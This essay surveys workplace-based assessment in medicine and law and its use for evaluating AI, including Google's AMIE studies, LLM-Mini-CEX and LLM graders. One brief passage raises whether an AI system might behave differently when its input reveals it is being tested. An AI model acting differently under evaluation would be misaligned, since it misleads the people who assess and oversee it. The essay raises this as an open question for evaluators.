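# Workplace-based assessment from medicine and law as a template for evaluating AI

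## How professionals are assessed at work, and what that assumes

Workplace-based assessment means judging professionals by their work in real or realistic settings instead of by written exam. An assessor may watch a junior doctor examine a patient, go through a trainee lawyer's files with her, or ask the nurses on a ward what a colleague is like to work with. Medicine developed most of the methods, and law uses several of them to train and license new lawyers. Since AI systems began to pass the written exams of both professions, evaluators have looked to these methods to find out whether a system can do the job.

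### Miller's pyramid

The usual framework for the field comes from the American medical educator George Miller. In *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, Miller (1990) divided competence into four levels, stacked as a pyramid: knows, knows how, shows how, and does.

In stroke treatment, a junior doctor who *knows* can list the conditions that rule out a clot-dissolving drug. One who *knows how* can read a written case that supplies the scan result and blood pressure, and say whether the patient should have the drug. One who *shows how* can manage a simulated stroke against the clock. At the top level, the doctor *does* it, treating a real patient who has left out important details, on a busy afternoon.

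The same person can do well at one level and poorly at another. In *Education Theory Made Practical*, Blazar, Krishnan and Mody describe a resident (a doctor in specialist training) who sees a woman two hours into a stroke. He delays the scan by taking a long history, and orders it without first checking her vital signs or blood sugar. When the scan comes back clear, he cannot name the contraindications to treatment, the target blood pressure or the dose. Afterwards he says he feels he knows a lot about stroke. A week later, after some reading, he handles two simulated cases well, but his supervisor still arranges for senior doctors to watch him with the next real ones.

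A legal version might start with a tenant facing eviction. A trainee lawyer knows the notice period a landlord must give. She knows how to apply the rule if she can read a set of facts, spot that the notice was defective and draft a defence. She shows how by interviewing an actor who plays the tenant and mentions the date on the notice only if asked. She does it when she represents a real tenant who has lost the notice and has a hearing on Thursday.

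Written exams test the lower two levels. Multiple-choice questions on facts test the bottom one, but van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues (2010), in *The assessment of professional competence*, report that the written certifying exams of the United States and Canada had by then moved up to "knows how" by replacing bare recall with short patient scenarios. Bar exams, with their multiple-choice questions and essays on invented facts, test much the same levels. Simulations test "shows how". Only observed work can reach "does", and it does not always do so. Blazar and colleagues class a supervisor's rating of a real consultation as "shows how", presumably because the doctor knows that someone is watching, while van der Vleuten and colleagues place workplace assessment at the top level. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, says the observation must be routine or covert, or else it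 becomes an exam held in a clinic. By that standard, an unannounced visit to a doctor's surgery by an actor posing as a patient counts as observation of real work.

Workplace-based assessment rests on the assumption that assessments of actual practice reflect a doctor's routine work much better than assessments under test conditions. Norcini calls this a "sensible but still unproved assumption".

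Norcini lists several problems with judging doctors by their patients' outcomes instead of observing their work. Doctors work in teams, so a patient's death or recovery is rarely due to one doctor. Patients with the same disease differ in how ill they are and in whether they follow advice, and doctors see different mixes of patients. Statistical adjustment only partly corrects for these differences. Estimating one doctor's record also takes a large number of patients, so the method works only for common conditions. Assessors can instead check the process of care, such as whether a diabetic patient had a foot examination. Doctors control this more directly, but doing the right thing does not guarantee that the patient gets better.

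### The instruments

A standardised patient, or in law a standardised client, is a person trained to play the same case in the same way for every candidate. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates go through a series of timed, simulated encounters, each scored on a set form. In the mini-clinical evaluation exercise (mini-CEX), a supervisor watches a short encounter with a real patient, rates it on a fixed form and gives feedback. In chart-stimulated recall, an assessor interviews a clinician about decisions recorded in a real patient's notes; the British form is called case-based discussion. Multisource feedback collects structured ratings of one professional from colleagues, other staff, and patients or clients. Trainees in both professions also compile portfolios of evidence about their own work, and Norcini warns that people left to choose the contents will include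 their best work.

Other instruments are used to decide what a person may do. An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a defined unit of professional work that a supervisor can hand over once they trust the trainee with it. The supervision level records how closely the supervisor still oversees that work, from letting the trainee only watch to letting them work unsupervised. Hospitals check a clinician's qualifications (credentialing) and grant permission to do named procedures on their premises (privileging). They then examine new or doubtful privileges closely through focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) and keep everyone else under continuing review through ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE). A professional's scope of practice is the set of activities, patients or matters they have permission to handle.

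### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which scores would come out the same if someone repeated the assessment with other cases and other assessors. Test theorists usually express it as a fraction, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. Let V be the variance between candidates' true standards, E the variance that a single case adds through its topic, its assessor and plain luck, and n the number of cases. Then, in the simplest version,

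reliability = V / (V + E/n)

If E is four times V, one case gives a reliability of 0.20, which is close to useless. Ten cases give 0.71 and twenty give 0.83.

The number of cases matters more for an exam's reliability than the objectivity of its scoring. Van der Vleuten and colleagues found that oral exams, though notorious for their subjectivity, become reliable when candidates meet enough cases and enough examiners. They also found that the OSCE, which was designed to be objective, is as unreliable as other exams when the sample is small. They estimated that even a barely reliable score requires at least three to four hours of testing.

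The fraction also depends on how much the candidates differ from one another. If V in the example were halved, the same ten cases would give 0.56. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, point out that reliability is typically lower in groups of similar learners. A class of identical candidates would produce a reliability of zero, however carefully the assessors scored them. A coefficient from a cohort of trainee doctors is therefore of little use to someone evaluating one AI system. They need the error in the system's own average, which is roughly the square root of E/n, with E measured on the system itself.

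Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they base on it. A test can be valid for one purpose and worthless for another. Cook and Hatala point out that calling an instrument "validated" means only that someone has collected evidence, so a reader still has to find out whether the evidence was favourable and whom it came from. They give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Its readings are consistent and strongly associated with prostate cancer, yet by 2016 few bodies recommended it for screening, because it led to needless biopsies and to treatment that often did patients no good. It remained useful for monitoring cancer that doctors had already diagnosed.

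### Kane's chain of inference

In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), the American test theorist Michael Kane set out how to argue for validity. He complained that the literature explained at length how to gather each kind of evidence but gave hardly any guidance on which kind to gather. He compared the field to a plane that has lost its radio and compass but is making excellent time. Kane proposed writing out the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion or an action, including every assumption, and then concentrating on the assumptions that seem weakest.

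The reasoning behind an assessment of professional work has four steps, which Cook and Hatala call scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. Suppose a supervisor watches a trainee lawyer interview four housing clients, rates each interview, and has to decide whether to let the trainee see such clients alone.

Scoring turns what happened in the room into a rating. It fails if the supervisor overlooks that the trainee never asked for the date on the notice. Generalisation uses four ratings to estimate the rating she would get over many similar interviews under the same conditions. It fails if the four clients happened to have easy problems. Extrapolation uses that estimate to predict how well she would do in her ordinary work, where a client may be hostile, papers may be missing and nobody is taking notes. The last step is to decide what she may do, which depends on the harm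 a mistake could cause as well as on her skill. A missed deadline can lose someone their home, so the supervisor might let her interview alone but still read every letter before it goes out. Where trainees are to work unsupervised, *Entrustment Decision Making*, a paper that proposes adding a "trusted" level to the top of Miller's pyramid, says the supervisor must also accept the risks of the task and judge that the trainee will act sensibly when something unexpected comes up.

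Strengthening one step can weaken another. Rotthoff, Kadmon and Harendza (2021), in *It does not have to be either or!*, observe that standardising a test makes the scores more objective and repeatable but makes the test less like the job. Repeatable scores support a claim about how the candidate would do on similar tests. If a student draws blood well from a model arm, it is still a guess that they will do it equally well on a patient with poor veins until someone checks by observing students with real patients.

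Evidence also tends to be weaker for the steps closer to the decision. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* tests a checklist for staff who prepare a surgical robot, and examines each step from scoring to decision. Yes-or-no items with written definitions supported the scoring, and agreement between independent, blinded raters supported generalisation. Extrapolation had partial support, since the candidates worked on a functioning robot and their scores correlated modestly with an established measure of technical skill. For the decision, the researchers concluded that the evidence justified using the checklist for feedback but not yet for accreditation.

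### Five premises, put as questions to an AI candidate

Evaluators of AI took an interest in workplace-based assessment because large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, passed versions of professional exams before anyone had shown that they could look after a patient or a client. By the spring of 2023 such models had reached passing scores on practice material for the US medical licensing exam, and OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam. For human candidates, a written pass is some evidence about the levels above it, since written tests predict OSCE performance to a large extent, as van der Vleuten and colleagues note. But that correlation comes from people who had been through medical training, which the AI systems had not, and Cook and Hatala write that, strictly speaking, validity evidence applies only to the purpose,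 context and group of learners that produced it.

Moving up the pyramid narrows the gap, but it also adds five assumptions about the candidate that assessors of people seldom need to state.

The first assumption is that the observed work is typical. Trainees try harder with an assessor in the room, which is why Norcini insists on routine or covert observation, but few can keep up the extra effort for a whole placement, and colleagues see the work that the assessor doesn't. For AI, the corresponding questions are whether a system works the same way under evaluation as in service, on the same kinds of input and with the same instructions and tools, and whether it matters if something in the input reveals that the case is a test.

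Raters must also be able to tell good work from bad. Supervisors have done the job themselves and have seen trainees go wrong, so they know where to look, though Rotthoff and colleagues warn that even trained raters tend to see what they expect. It is unclear whether supervisors can also judge the work of a language model. They can infer something about a trainee from a well-organised note or a fluent letter of advice, but perhaps not as much about a model. They might also miss errors after reviewing hundreds of outputs in a day.

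Assessors then have to infer from the cases they saw how someone would handle the cases they did not see. This is hard even with people because of case specificity, the finding that performance on one case only weakly predicts performance on another. Assessors respond by sampling more cases and by relying on a general sense of what someone with a given training can do. For an AI system, which cases should evaluators sample, and how many? If it gets a difficult case right, can they assume it would also get an easier one right?

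Assessments of doctors take for granted that the person who passed is the person who will practise. This is reasonable because a licence names one person, whose skills change over months and years. With an AI system, anyone using the evidence first has to establish that the system evaluators tested is the one that will be put to work. That requires deciding how much the developer may change the model, its instructions or the tools it can call before the evaluators have to start again.

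The remaining premise is that someone can hold the person to account. Regulators suspend licences, clients sue, and most professionals would be ashamed to have hurt someone through carelessness. The last step of Kane's chain relies heavily on this premise, since a supervisor can leave most of a trainee's work unobserved partly because the trainee has her own reasons to stop and ask for help. If an AI system harms a patient or loses a client's case, is the developer responsible, or the hospital or firm that installed it, or the professional who signed off its work? And would penalising them change what the system does with the next case?

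## Simulated patient examinations

Medical schools and licensing bodies in many countries use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) to test the "shows how" level of Miller's pyramid. Google has run OSCE-style studies in which a chatbot and practising doctors consult with the same actors.

### How an OSCE works

Ronald Harden and colleagues at the University of Dundee described the format in the *British Medical Journal* in 1975. Medical schools at the time usually examined students on one or two real patients, so a student's mark depended heavily on which patient and examiner they got. Harden's students instead moved round a series of stations in a hospital ward. At one station they might take a history or do part of a physical examination, and at the next they answered questions about their findings. At some stations an examiner marked them against a checklist written in advance.

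A typical OSCE now has 8 to 12 stations, according to the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*. At one station, an actor might play a man with chest pain. He tells every candidate that his chest feels tight, but mentions that his father died of a heart attack at 48 only if they ask about his family. After eight minutes a bell rings and the candidate moves to the next room, where another actor plays a patient with a headache.

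The examiner can mark with a checklist (did the candidate ask about the family?) or a global rating, an overall judgement of how well the candidate did. Checklists can reward thoroughness at the expense of judgement, although they look more objective. Brian Hodges and colleagues showed this in 1999 by having students, residents and experienced family doctors interview standardised patients. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores, probably because they skipped questions whose answers they did not need.

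Many schools combine the two to set a pass mark, by a method called borderline regression. At each station the examiner fills in the checklist and separately gives a global rating, say 0 for a clear fail, 1 for borderline, 2 for a clear pass and 3 for excellent. When all the candidates have finished, the school plots checklist scores against global ratings and fits a straight line. Suppose the line is

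checklist score = 42 + 13 × global rating

If borderline candidates average 55 on a station's checklist, the pass mark for that station is 55. On a harder station, candidates with the same global rating score lower on the checklist, so the pass mark is lower.

This method only works with a group of candidates of mixed ability. Someone testing a single AI system would have to take the line from human candidates, who tend to make a good overall impression when they complete the checklist. A chatbot that works through every standard question, whether or not the answers matter, may complete the checklist and still make a poor overall impression. Google's researchers compared their chatbot with doctors instead of setting a pass mark, so their results depend on how good those doctors were.

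### What the scores predict

Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) studied whether scores on Canada's clinical skills exam predicted complaints to medical regulators. They followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec who had taken the exam between 1993 and 1996. A doctor who scored two standard deviations lower than another on communication had a complaint rate about 38% higher. Scores on a written test of clinical decision-making also predicted complaints.

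That is decent evidence for extrapolation, Kane's step from test conditions to ordinary work, though a 38% difference leaves a lot unexplained. The evidence also comes from people, and a doctor who interrupts an actor probably interrupts patients too, out of habit. To repeat the study for AI, researchers would need OSCE scores for many systems and years of complaints about each, and developers rarely leave a system unchanged for that long.

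The United States introduced its own exam with actors, Step 2 Clinical Skills (Step 2 CS), in 2004. Candidates travelled to one of five cities, saw twelve actors in a day and paid about $1,300 plus travel. Nearly all students from American medical schools passed, and critics questioned whether the exam was worth the money. The organisers suspended it in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in January 2021 they abandoned their plan to bring back an improved version. Cost would be less of a problem for an AI system, because one exam would cover every patient it sees until the developer changes the system.

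### AMIE against primary care doctors

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research chatbot that Google built by training a large language model on medical exam questions, transcripts of real consultations and many simulated ones. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors from Canada and India on 159 scenarios.

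Twenty actors played the patients. For each scenario, an actor had two consultations by text chat, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each lasted at most 20 minutes. AMIE or the doctor then filled in a form with a management plan and a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The actor and three specialists in the relevant field rated the consultation. The specialists had the answer key but did not know whose work they were reading.

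AMIE's lists contained the right diagnosis more often, whether the researchers counted only the top item or all ten. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 scales and the actors on 25 of 26, including those for empathy. AMIE and the doctors did not differ significantly on the specialists' other two scales, which covered whether the candidate had made anything up and whether it had appropriately recommended escalation, for instance to an in-person consultation. AMIE's diagnostic advantage was clearest in respiratory and internal medicine, which supplied 48 of the scenarios. It was not statistically significant in cardiology, gastroenterology, or the combined group of obstetrics, gynaecology and urology.

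Tu and colleagues also tried to find out where AMIE's advantage came from by having it produce diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' consultations. According to an automated grader, these were about as accurate as the diagnoses AMIE reached from its own interviews, and both sets were more accurate than the doctors' own lists. So the doctors had asked good enough questions but had either drawn worse conclusions from the answers or written down fewer diagnoses (5.4 on average, compared with AMIE's ten). An OSCE is supposed to test the interview, but AMIE and the doctors were roughly even at gathering information, and AMIE's lead in diagnosis came from a skill that a written case would also have tested.

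### Images, repeat visits and a supervising doctor

In a text-only consultation, a patient cannot show the doctor a rash. Saab, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing conversational diagnostic AI with multimodal reasoning*, therefore tested a version of AMIE that can interpret images, again against primary care doctors. Their 105 scenarios included skin photographs, heart tracings and clinical documents, which the actors uploaded during the chat. In the study's 2025 preprint, Saab, Freyberg and colleagues reported that specialists rated AMIE above the doctors on 7 of 9 scales for handling this material and on 29 of 32 others. Uploads supply some of what text leaves out, but the patient still has to know what to photograph.

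Doctors also have to decide what to do after the diagnosis, and to change the treatment if it fails. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors from Canada and India on 100 scenarios, each spread over three visits with new symptoms and test results each time. Both had access to 627 clinical guidelines, mostly from NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service in England. The doctors could take notes and reread earlier conversations. After each visit, AMIE and the doctor each wrote a management plan, which three specialists judged. The table gives the share of plans that passed, with AMIE first and the doctors second.

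| Specialists' judgement | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |

AMIE named the drug, the dose and the duration of treatment. The doctors may have been less precise because they were typing into a blank box, whereas in a clinic the ordering software offers standard doses and a pharmacist checks the result. They were also working from British guidelines that they may not have used in their own practice, although they had unlimited time to read them after each consultation.

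The same researchers also built a multiple-choice test of drug knowledge. On the harder questions, with drug references available, AMIE got 57.9% right and the doctors 47.8%. The questions were probably harder than everyday prescribing, since the researchers kept only those that the underlying model could not answer without the drug's label. Still, a system can evidently have large gaps in its drug knowledge that 100 scenarios do not expose, even if specialists approve its treatments nine times out of ten.

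*Nature* published the referees' reports on *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* in the paper's peer review file. One referee, a doctor, read sample transcripts and tried the system, AMIE. This referee thought the human doctor in a rheumatoid arthritis case had jumped to a conclusion without asking enough questions, and other doctors who saw the transcript agreed that it was worrying as a baseline. A second sample looked more like normal practice. Two transcripts cannot show that the doctors in the study were weak, but AMIE's margin over them means little until someone checks the rest of the transcripts.

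The referee also criticized AMIE for being slow and asking a lot of questions, like a medical student who has not yet learned which ones narrow down the diagnosis. This resembles Hodges's finding about checklists, though the AMIE studies relied mainly on rating scales, which should be less vulnerable to this problem. The referee objected to errors in AMIE's intermediate reasoning as well. In one example, AMIE planned to warn a patient with depression about the symptoms of heart attack and stroke, though the final plan did not include this warning.

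Another referee asked whether AMIE was already obsolete. The researchers had built this version on Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's general-purpose models. When they tested which of the system's components mattered, the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did substantially better than AMIE without AMIE's special training or machinery. Liévin and colleagues accept in the published paper that some of that machinery may become unnecessary as general models improve, and they describe AMIE's performance as a snapshot in time. A hospital reading the paper in 2026 would probably be considering a newer system and would have to decide how much of the result applies to it.

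The researchers eventually agreed to release all 120 scenarios, including 20 they had used during development. This lets outsiders check whether the cases were realistic. However, exam boards usually keep their scripts secret for good reason, and developers of later models may train on the released scenarios, deliberately or not.

In all these studies AMIE gave its conclusions directly to the patient. Elahe Vedadi and colleagues at Google (2025) tested a more restricted version, g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE), which takes the history and writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, but does not give the patient individual medical advice. A primary care doctor later edits the write-up and decides what to tell the patient. In 60 scenarios, the researchers compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors working under the same restriction. Raters preferred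 g-AMIE's histories, summaries and proposed plans. The researchers caution that clinicians do not normally work this way and had not trained for it, so the comparison probably underestimates them. The design is closer to how a clinic might use such a system, but the outcome depends partly on whether the overseeing doctor catches mistakes, which a test of the chatbot alone cannot measure.

### Text chat, helpful actors and rehearsal

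The most obvious complaint about these studies is that text chat handicaps the doctors. Tu and colleagues concede that doctors are more used to consulting by telephone or video, and that those in their study had only two practice sessions with the interface. Ruling out physical examination also disadvantages only the doctors, who lose one of their main tools when they cannot, for example, press on a painful abdomen. AMIE could not have examined the patients anyway.

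The format may have affected the ratings too. AMIE wrote considerably more than the doctors and organised it better, and Tu and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken this as a sign of time and care. The format also weakened the blinding. The researchers instructed both AMIE and the doctors not to reveal whether they were human, but they acknowledge in their supplement that the two wrote in noticeably different styles, so an actor who had read a dozen of these conversations could probably guess which were with AMIE.

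The actors were easier to interview than many patients. They included medical students, residents and nurse practitioners and, according to the supplement, may have described their symptoms in a more structured and clinical way than patients usually do. Real patients forget things, feel embarrassed, or think an important symptom is irrelevant. Liévin and colleagues wrote some patients who withheld information, but their cases still had definite answers. In separate tests with software-simulated patients, Tu and colleagues found that AMIE handled a range of personalities but diagnosed less accurately when the patient's English was poor.

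Only ten of the 159 diagnostic scenarios were designed around patients with no new condition to worry about. Much of primary care consists of ruling disease out, so a system that suspected disease in everyone would do far better in this exam than in a real clinic. AMIE seemed to do well on these ten cases, but they are too few to be sure.

AMIE had also trained on simulated consultations. In each round, Google generated 11,686 of them, covering 5,230 conditions, with AMIE playing both doctor and patient. Another copy of AMIE, which had the correct diagnosis, gave the doctor feedback on its questions, empathy and professionalism. The doctor then repeated the consultation with the same patient. The researchers discarded conversations that failed to reach an accurate diagnosis and trained AMIE on the others. The conversations, which the researchers designed to look like text chats, averaged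 21 turns, compared with 150 in the transcripts of real appointments.

Medical students also practise for OSCEs, so rehearsal alone does not discredit the result. But students have also spent months on wards with patients who do not follow a script, and examiners rely on that experience. AMIE's experience of actual clinics came from transcripts, including about 89,000 real conversations. Its simulated patients were instructed to answer truthfully, and its simulated consultations were supposed to end with a diagnosis and a plan. If AMIE learned habits from these simulations that work better with actors than with patients, an OSCE will not detect the problem.

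Defenders of the AMIE studies can reply that hardly any human candidate faces so strict a test. An OSCE examiner can see who the candidate is, and a ward supervisor may have known the trainee for months. In the AMIE studies, three specialists rated each case without knowing whose work they were judging. AMIE also faced 159 cases, while a student might face ten, so the error in its average score is about a quarter as large.

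The paired design also helps, because AMIE and the doctors are scored on the same cases. An unusually hard case lowers both scores, so most of its difficulty cancels in the difference between them. Differences between actors cancel too, since the same actor plays the case both times. Randomising the order prevents either side from always benefiting from the actor's practice.

The reply is right about all this. Medicine also uses simulations to assess its own trainees, so anyone who dismisses the studies as "only simulations" should probably be more worried about those assessments. The reply is stronger for AMIE than for the doctors, though, because twenty doctors supplied all the human consultations in the diagnostic study, about eight each, which is a small sample of doctors regardless of the number of cases. A fair comparison on identical cases also shows only who is better at those cases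 in that medium, not whether the ranking would hold with patients who describe their symptoms badly. Finding that out requires testing AI systems with other people. Google has since tried AMIE with real patients at an urgent care clinic, with safety supervisors watching.

### When members of the public use the chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to how people consult chatbots at home. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten written medical scenarios each. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever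 they would normally use. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with chatbots, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

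The transcripts show how a score of about 95% fell to about 34%. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, and some of this loss came from what users did not tell them. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out necessary information. The rest of the loss came from how users chose among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

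The models made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These figures are not directly comparable with AMIE's. The three models were general-purpose chatbots from 2024 with no special training in taking a history. AMIE leads the interview, whereas Bean's users often had to decide what to mention. A newer system that asked better questions might well recover some of the missing information. Bean's participants were not ill, so they were also acting, but without training or a script for the conversation.

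But the studies also measured different things, and better questions would not change that. In the AMIE studies, specialists marked the diagnosis and plan that AMIE wrote down, while Bean and colleagues marked what the user decided to do. Marking the candidate's diagnosis and plan makes sense in an OSCE for humans, because the examiner is assessing the doctor, and a doctor in practice can often examine or treat the patient there and then. With a chatbot at home, nothing happens unless the user acts on the advice. An OSCE could cover this fairly easily by asking each actor at the end what they now think is wrong and what they plan to do about it. Ideally, the actors would not have memorised the answer.

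Removing people from the exam would make it cheaper still. Zonghai Yao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called MedQA-CS, based on the abandoned Step 2 CS. One language model acts as the medical student and completes text versions of the exam's tasks, and another acts as the examiner and marks its answers. There are no actors, so researchers can rerun the whole exam whenever a developer changes the system, which would be impractical with the 20 actors and 33 specialists that Tu and colleagues needed. Yao and colleagues compared the automated marks with experts' marks, which supports the scoring but doesn't show whether a model that does well on the text version would do well with a person.

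Bean and colleagues tested something close to this by repeating their experiment with a language model in place of each human participant. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results varied less. Their scores correlated only weakly with those of real users, so the simulation did not reliably predict which combinations of model and scenario would go badly. Multiple-choice questions on the same conditions were no better at predicting this, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

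Simulated users may improve, and they are already useful for finding failures, such as AMIE's trouble with patients whose English is poor. Relying on them to show that a system works well is riskier. Liévin and colleagues compared versions of AMIE with newer Gemini models by rerunning their OSCE with software as the patients and the markers. The newer model's lead may be real, but no actors or patients took part in the comparison.

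## Direct observation and the mini-CEX

Supervisors use the mini-clinical evaluation exercise (mini-CEX) to see how trainees treat real patients. Researchers in China adapted it for chatbots in 2023. Two years later, doctors in Boston watched a version of AMIE interview 100 of their clinic's patients.

### What the supervisor does

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists, developed the mini-CEX in the 1990s. It was a shorter alternative to an exercise in which an examiner spent about two hours watching a trainee take one patient's full history and perform a physical exam. ABIM's *Mini-CEX* allows 10 to 20 minutes for each assessment, which can take place in a clinic, on a ward or in an emergency department, and encourages supervisors to do at least one in each of a trainee's postings.

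The supervisor rates interviewing, physical examination, professionalism, clinical judgement, counselling, organisation and efficiency, and overall competence, each from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 are unsatisfactory, 4 to 6 satisfactory and 7 to 9 superior. ABIM recommends choosing the band first and then the number within it. A 4 is officially satisfactory but marginal, and means that the trainee needs extra help.

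Suppose a resident sees a man with swollen ankles. She asks good questions and explains her plan clearly, but she listens to his lungs through his shirt and never looks at the veins in his neck. Her supervisor might give her 7 for interviewing and 4 for physical examination, then take her back to the bedside and show her what she missed. ABIM intends the exercise mainly for this kind of teaching, so it wants prompt, specific feedback.

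In a mini-CEX, unlike an OSCE, the patient is whoever turns up, and the supervisor may have worked with the trainee for weeks. *The Mini-CEX* (Norcini, Blank and colleagues, 2003) analysed 1,228 encounters in which 316 supervisors rated 421 residents. It concluded that the scores were about as dependable as those from exams with standardised patients and covered a much broader range of settings and problems. Some residents get harder patients than others, and the paper reports that supervisors slightly overcompensate for this when they mark.

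### How supervisors rate people they know

Supervisors rarely give low marks. In *Variability and dimensionality of students' and supervisors' mini-CEX scores*, a study of medical students on clinical placements, scores clustered near the top of the scale, and supervisors' scores did so even more than students' self-ratings. The researchers suggest that supervisors who have to both coach and judge usually put coaching first. Raters in experiments, who have no working relationship with the trainee, use much more of the scale.

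There are also more mundane explanations. *Examining the nature of feedback within the Mini Clinical Evaluation Exercise (Mini-CEX)* covers 1,427 forms from a university where students had to hand in six forms a semester and could choose their best. The researchers also cite earlier work in which assessors working alone hesitated to give a low mark because no colleague could confirm it and they would have to explain it to the student straight away.

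The ratings are also less independent than they look. In the study of clinical placements, scores for all six domains rose and fell together, even for skills as different as counselling and organisation. A factor analysis, which looks for the smallest number of underlying qualities that could explain the correlations, found only one. This could be because good students are good at everything, or because of a halo effect, in which supervisors form a general impression and rate every domain to match.

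In *Validating an assessment and feedback instrument for use in dietetics education*, supervisors told weak, adequate and strong students apart in scripted consultations, and agreed best with an expert panel about the weak and strong ones. The same paper cites an experiment in which raters agreed only 53% to 55% of the time, even after a training workshop. Supervisors may also sometimes not watch the encounter at all. In a survey reported in *Chinese doctors' views on workplace-based assessment*, only about two-thirds of trainees and supervisors agreed that supervisors had directly observed the encounters.

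The wording of the scale may be part of the problem. "Satisfactory" could mean satisfactory for a first-year trainee or for a specialist. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing clinical skills, describes a British study in which a mini-CEX with descriptions matched to the trainees' stage of training gave more reliable scores than the traditional version. Supervisors also decide every day how closely to watch a trainee, and *Guidelines* reports growing evidence for scales based on how much supervision the trainee needs, but does not present the question as settled.

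The *mini CEX Rater Assessment Form* (2022) from ACGME, the body that accredits American residency programmes, combines the two approaches. It keeps the nine-point scales, but the supervisor also records how they would supervise the resident in this skill in future, ranging from not allowing it at all to allowing it unsupervised. A supervision-based scale does not stop trainees from selecting favourable evidence, however. Trainee anaesthetists in Australia and New Zealand use one, but they choose their own cases and supervisors, according to *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment*.

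### A mini-CEX for chatbots

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2023) seem to have been the first to adapt the form directly for language models, in *LLM-Mini-CEX*. They consulted 34 doctors over three rounds and settled on 23 yes-or-no items plus an overall grade.

| Mini-CEX | Nearest equivalent in LLM-Mini-CEX |
|---|---|
| Medical interviewing | Medical interviewing (8 items) |
| Physical examination | None |
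| Professionalism | Humanistic care (8 items) |
| Clinical judgement | Diagnosis and treatment (7 items) |
| Counselling | Items on explaining conclusions and treatment, under other headings |
| Organisation and efficiency | One item on not prolonging the conversation, under humanistic care |
| Overall competence | Overall competence (three grades) |

The researchers also replaced the patient with a language model trained on 120,000 online conversations between doctors and patients, and the supervisor with ChatGPT, which marked the transcripts one item at a time. This is closer to an automated OSCE than to a mini-CEX, because it involved no real patient or supervisor. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patient understood its own symptoms clearly, unlike many real patients.

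To check ChatGPT's marking, they compared it with human marks on 500 transcripts. They concluded that ChatGPT could replace human markers on 11 items where they said the two agreed more than 80% of the time, but their results show only nine such items. Agreement was nearly perfect on empathy and patience, but ranged from 31% to 58% on whether the diagnoses, plans and explanations were accurate.

Even high agreement rates can be misleading. ChatGPT agreed with the human markers 99.4% of the time on patience, but the error rates imply that the humans had passed all 500 transcripts, so a marker that passed every transcript without reading it would have agreed with them 100% of the time. On handling emergencies, agreement was 87%. The error rates imply that ChatGPT gave credit in about 72 transcripts, and the humans gave credit in only seven of those. A marker that never gave credit would have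 agreed with the humans 98.6% of the time. ChatGPT's mistakes on this item were also the dangerous kind, because each one gave credit to a chatbot that the humans had failed.

Shi and colleagues then compared four chatbots on 18 cases. Human markers gave GPT-4 96% of the available marks for humanistic care, but only 51% for diagnosis and treatment and 35% for interviewing, because the chatbots hardly asked the patient anything. ChatGPT's scores ranked the four in the same overall order as the human scores, which the researchers took as evidence that it could be used to compare systems. However, ChatGPT was one of the four, and its scores spanned only about 7 percentage points, while the human scores spanned 26.

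### Language models as raters

Researchers have since tested newer models on transcripts of human trainees and compared the models' marks with those of experienced teachers. In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, Geathers, Hicke and colleagues (2025) gave four models the transcripts of ten OSCE interviews and a rubric of five-point scales. On average, the models matched the experts' agreed score 27% to 44% of the time and came within one point of it 67% to 87% of the time. Coming within one point is a loose standard, since a rater who always answered 3 would meet it unless the experts had given a 1 or a 5. GPT-4o, one of the four models, gave almost identical scores when the researchers reran it, so averaging several runs would not have removed its errors.

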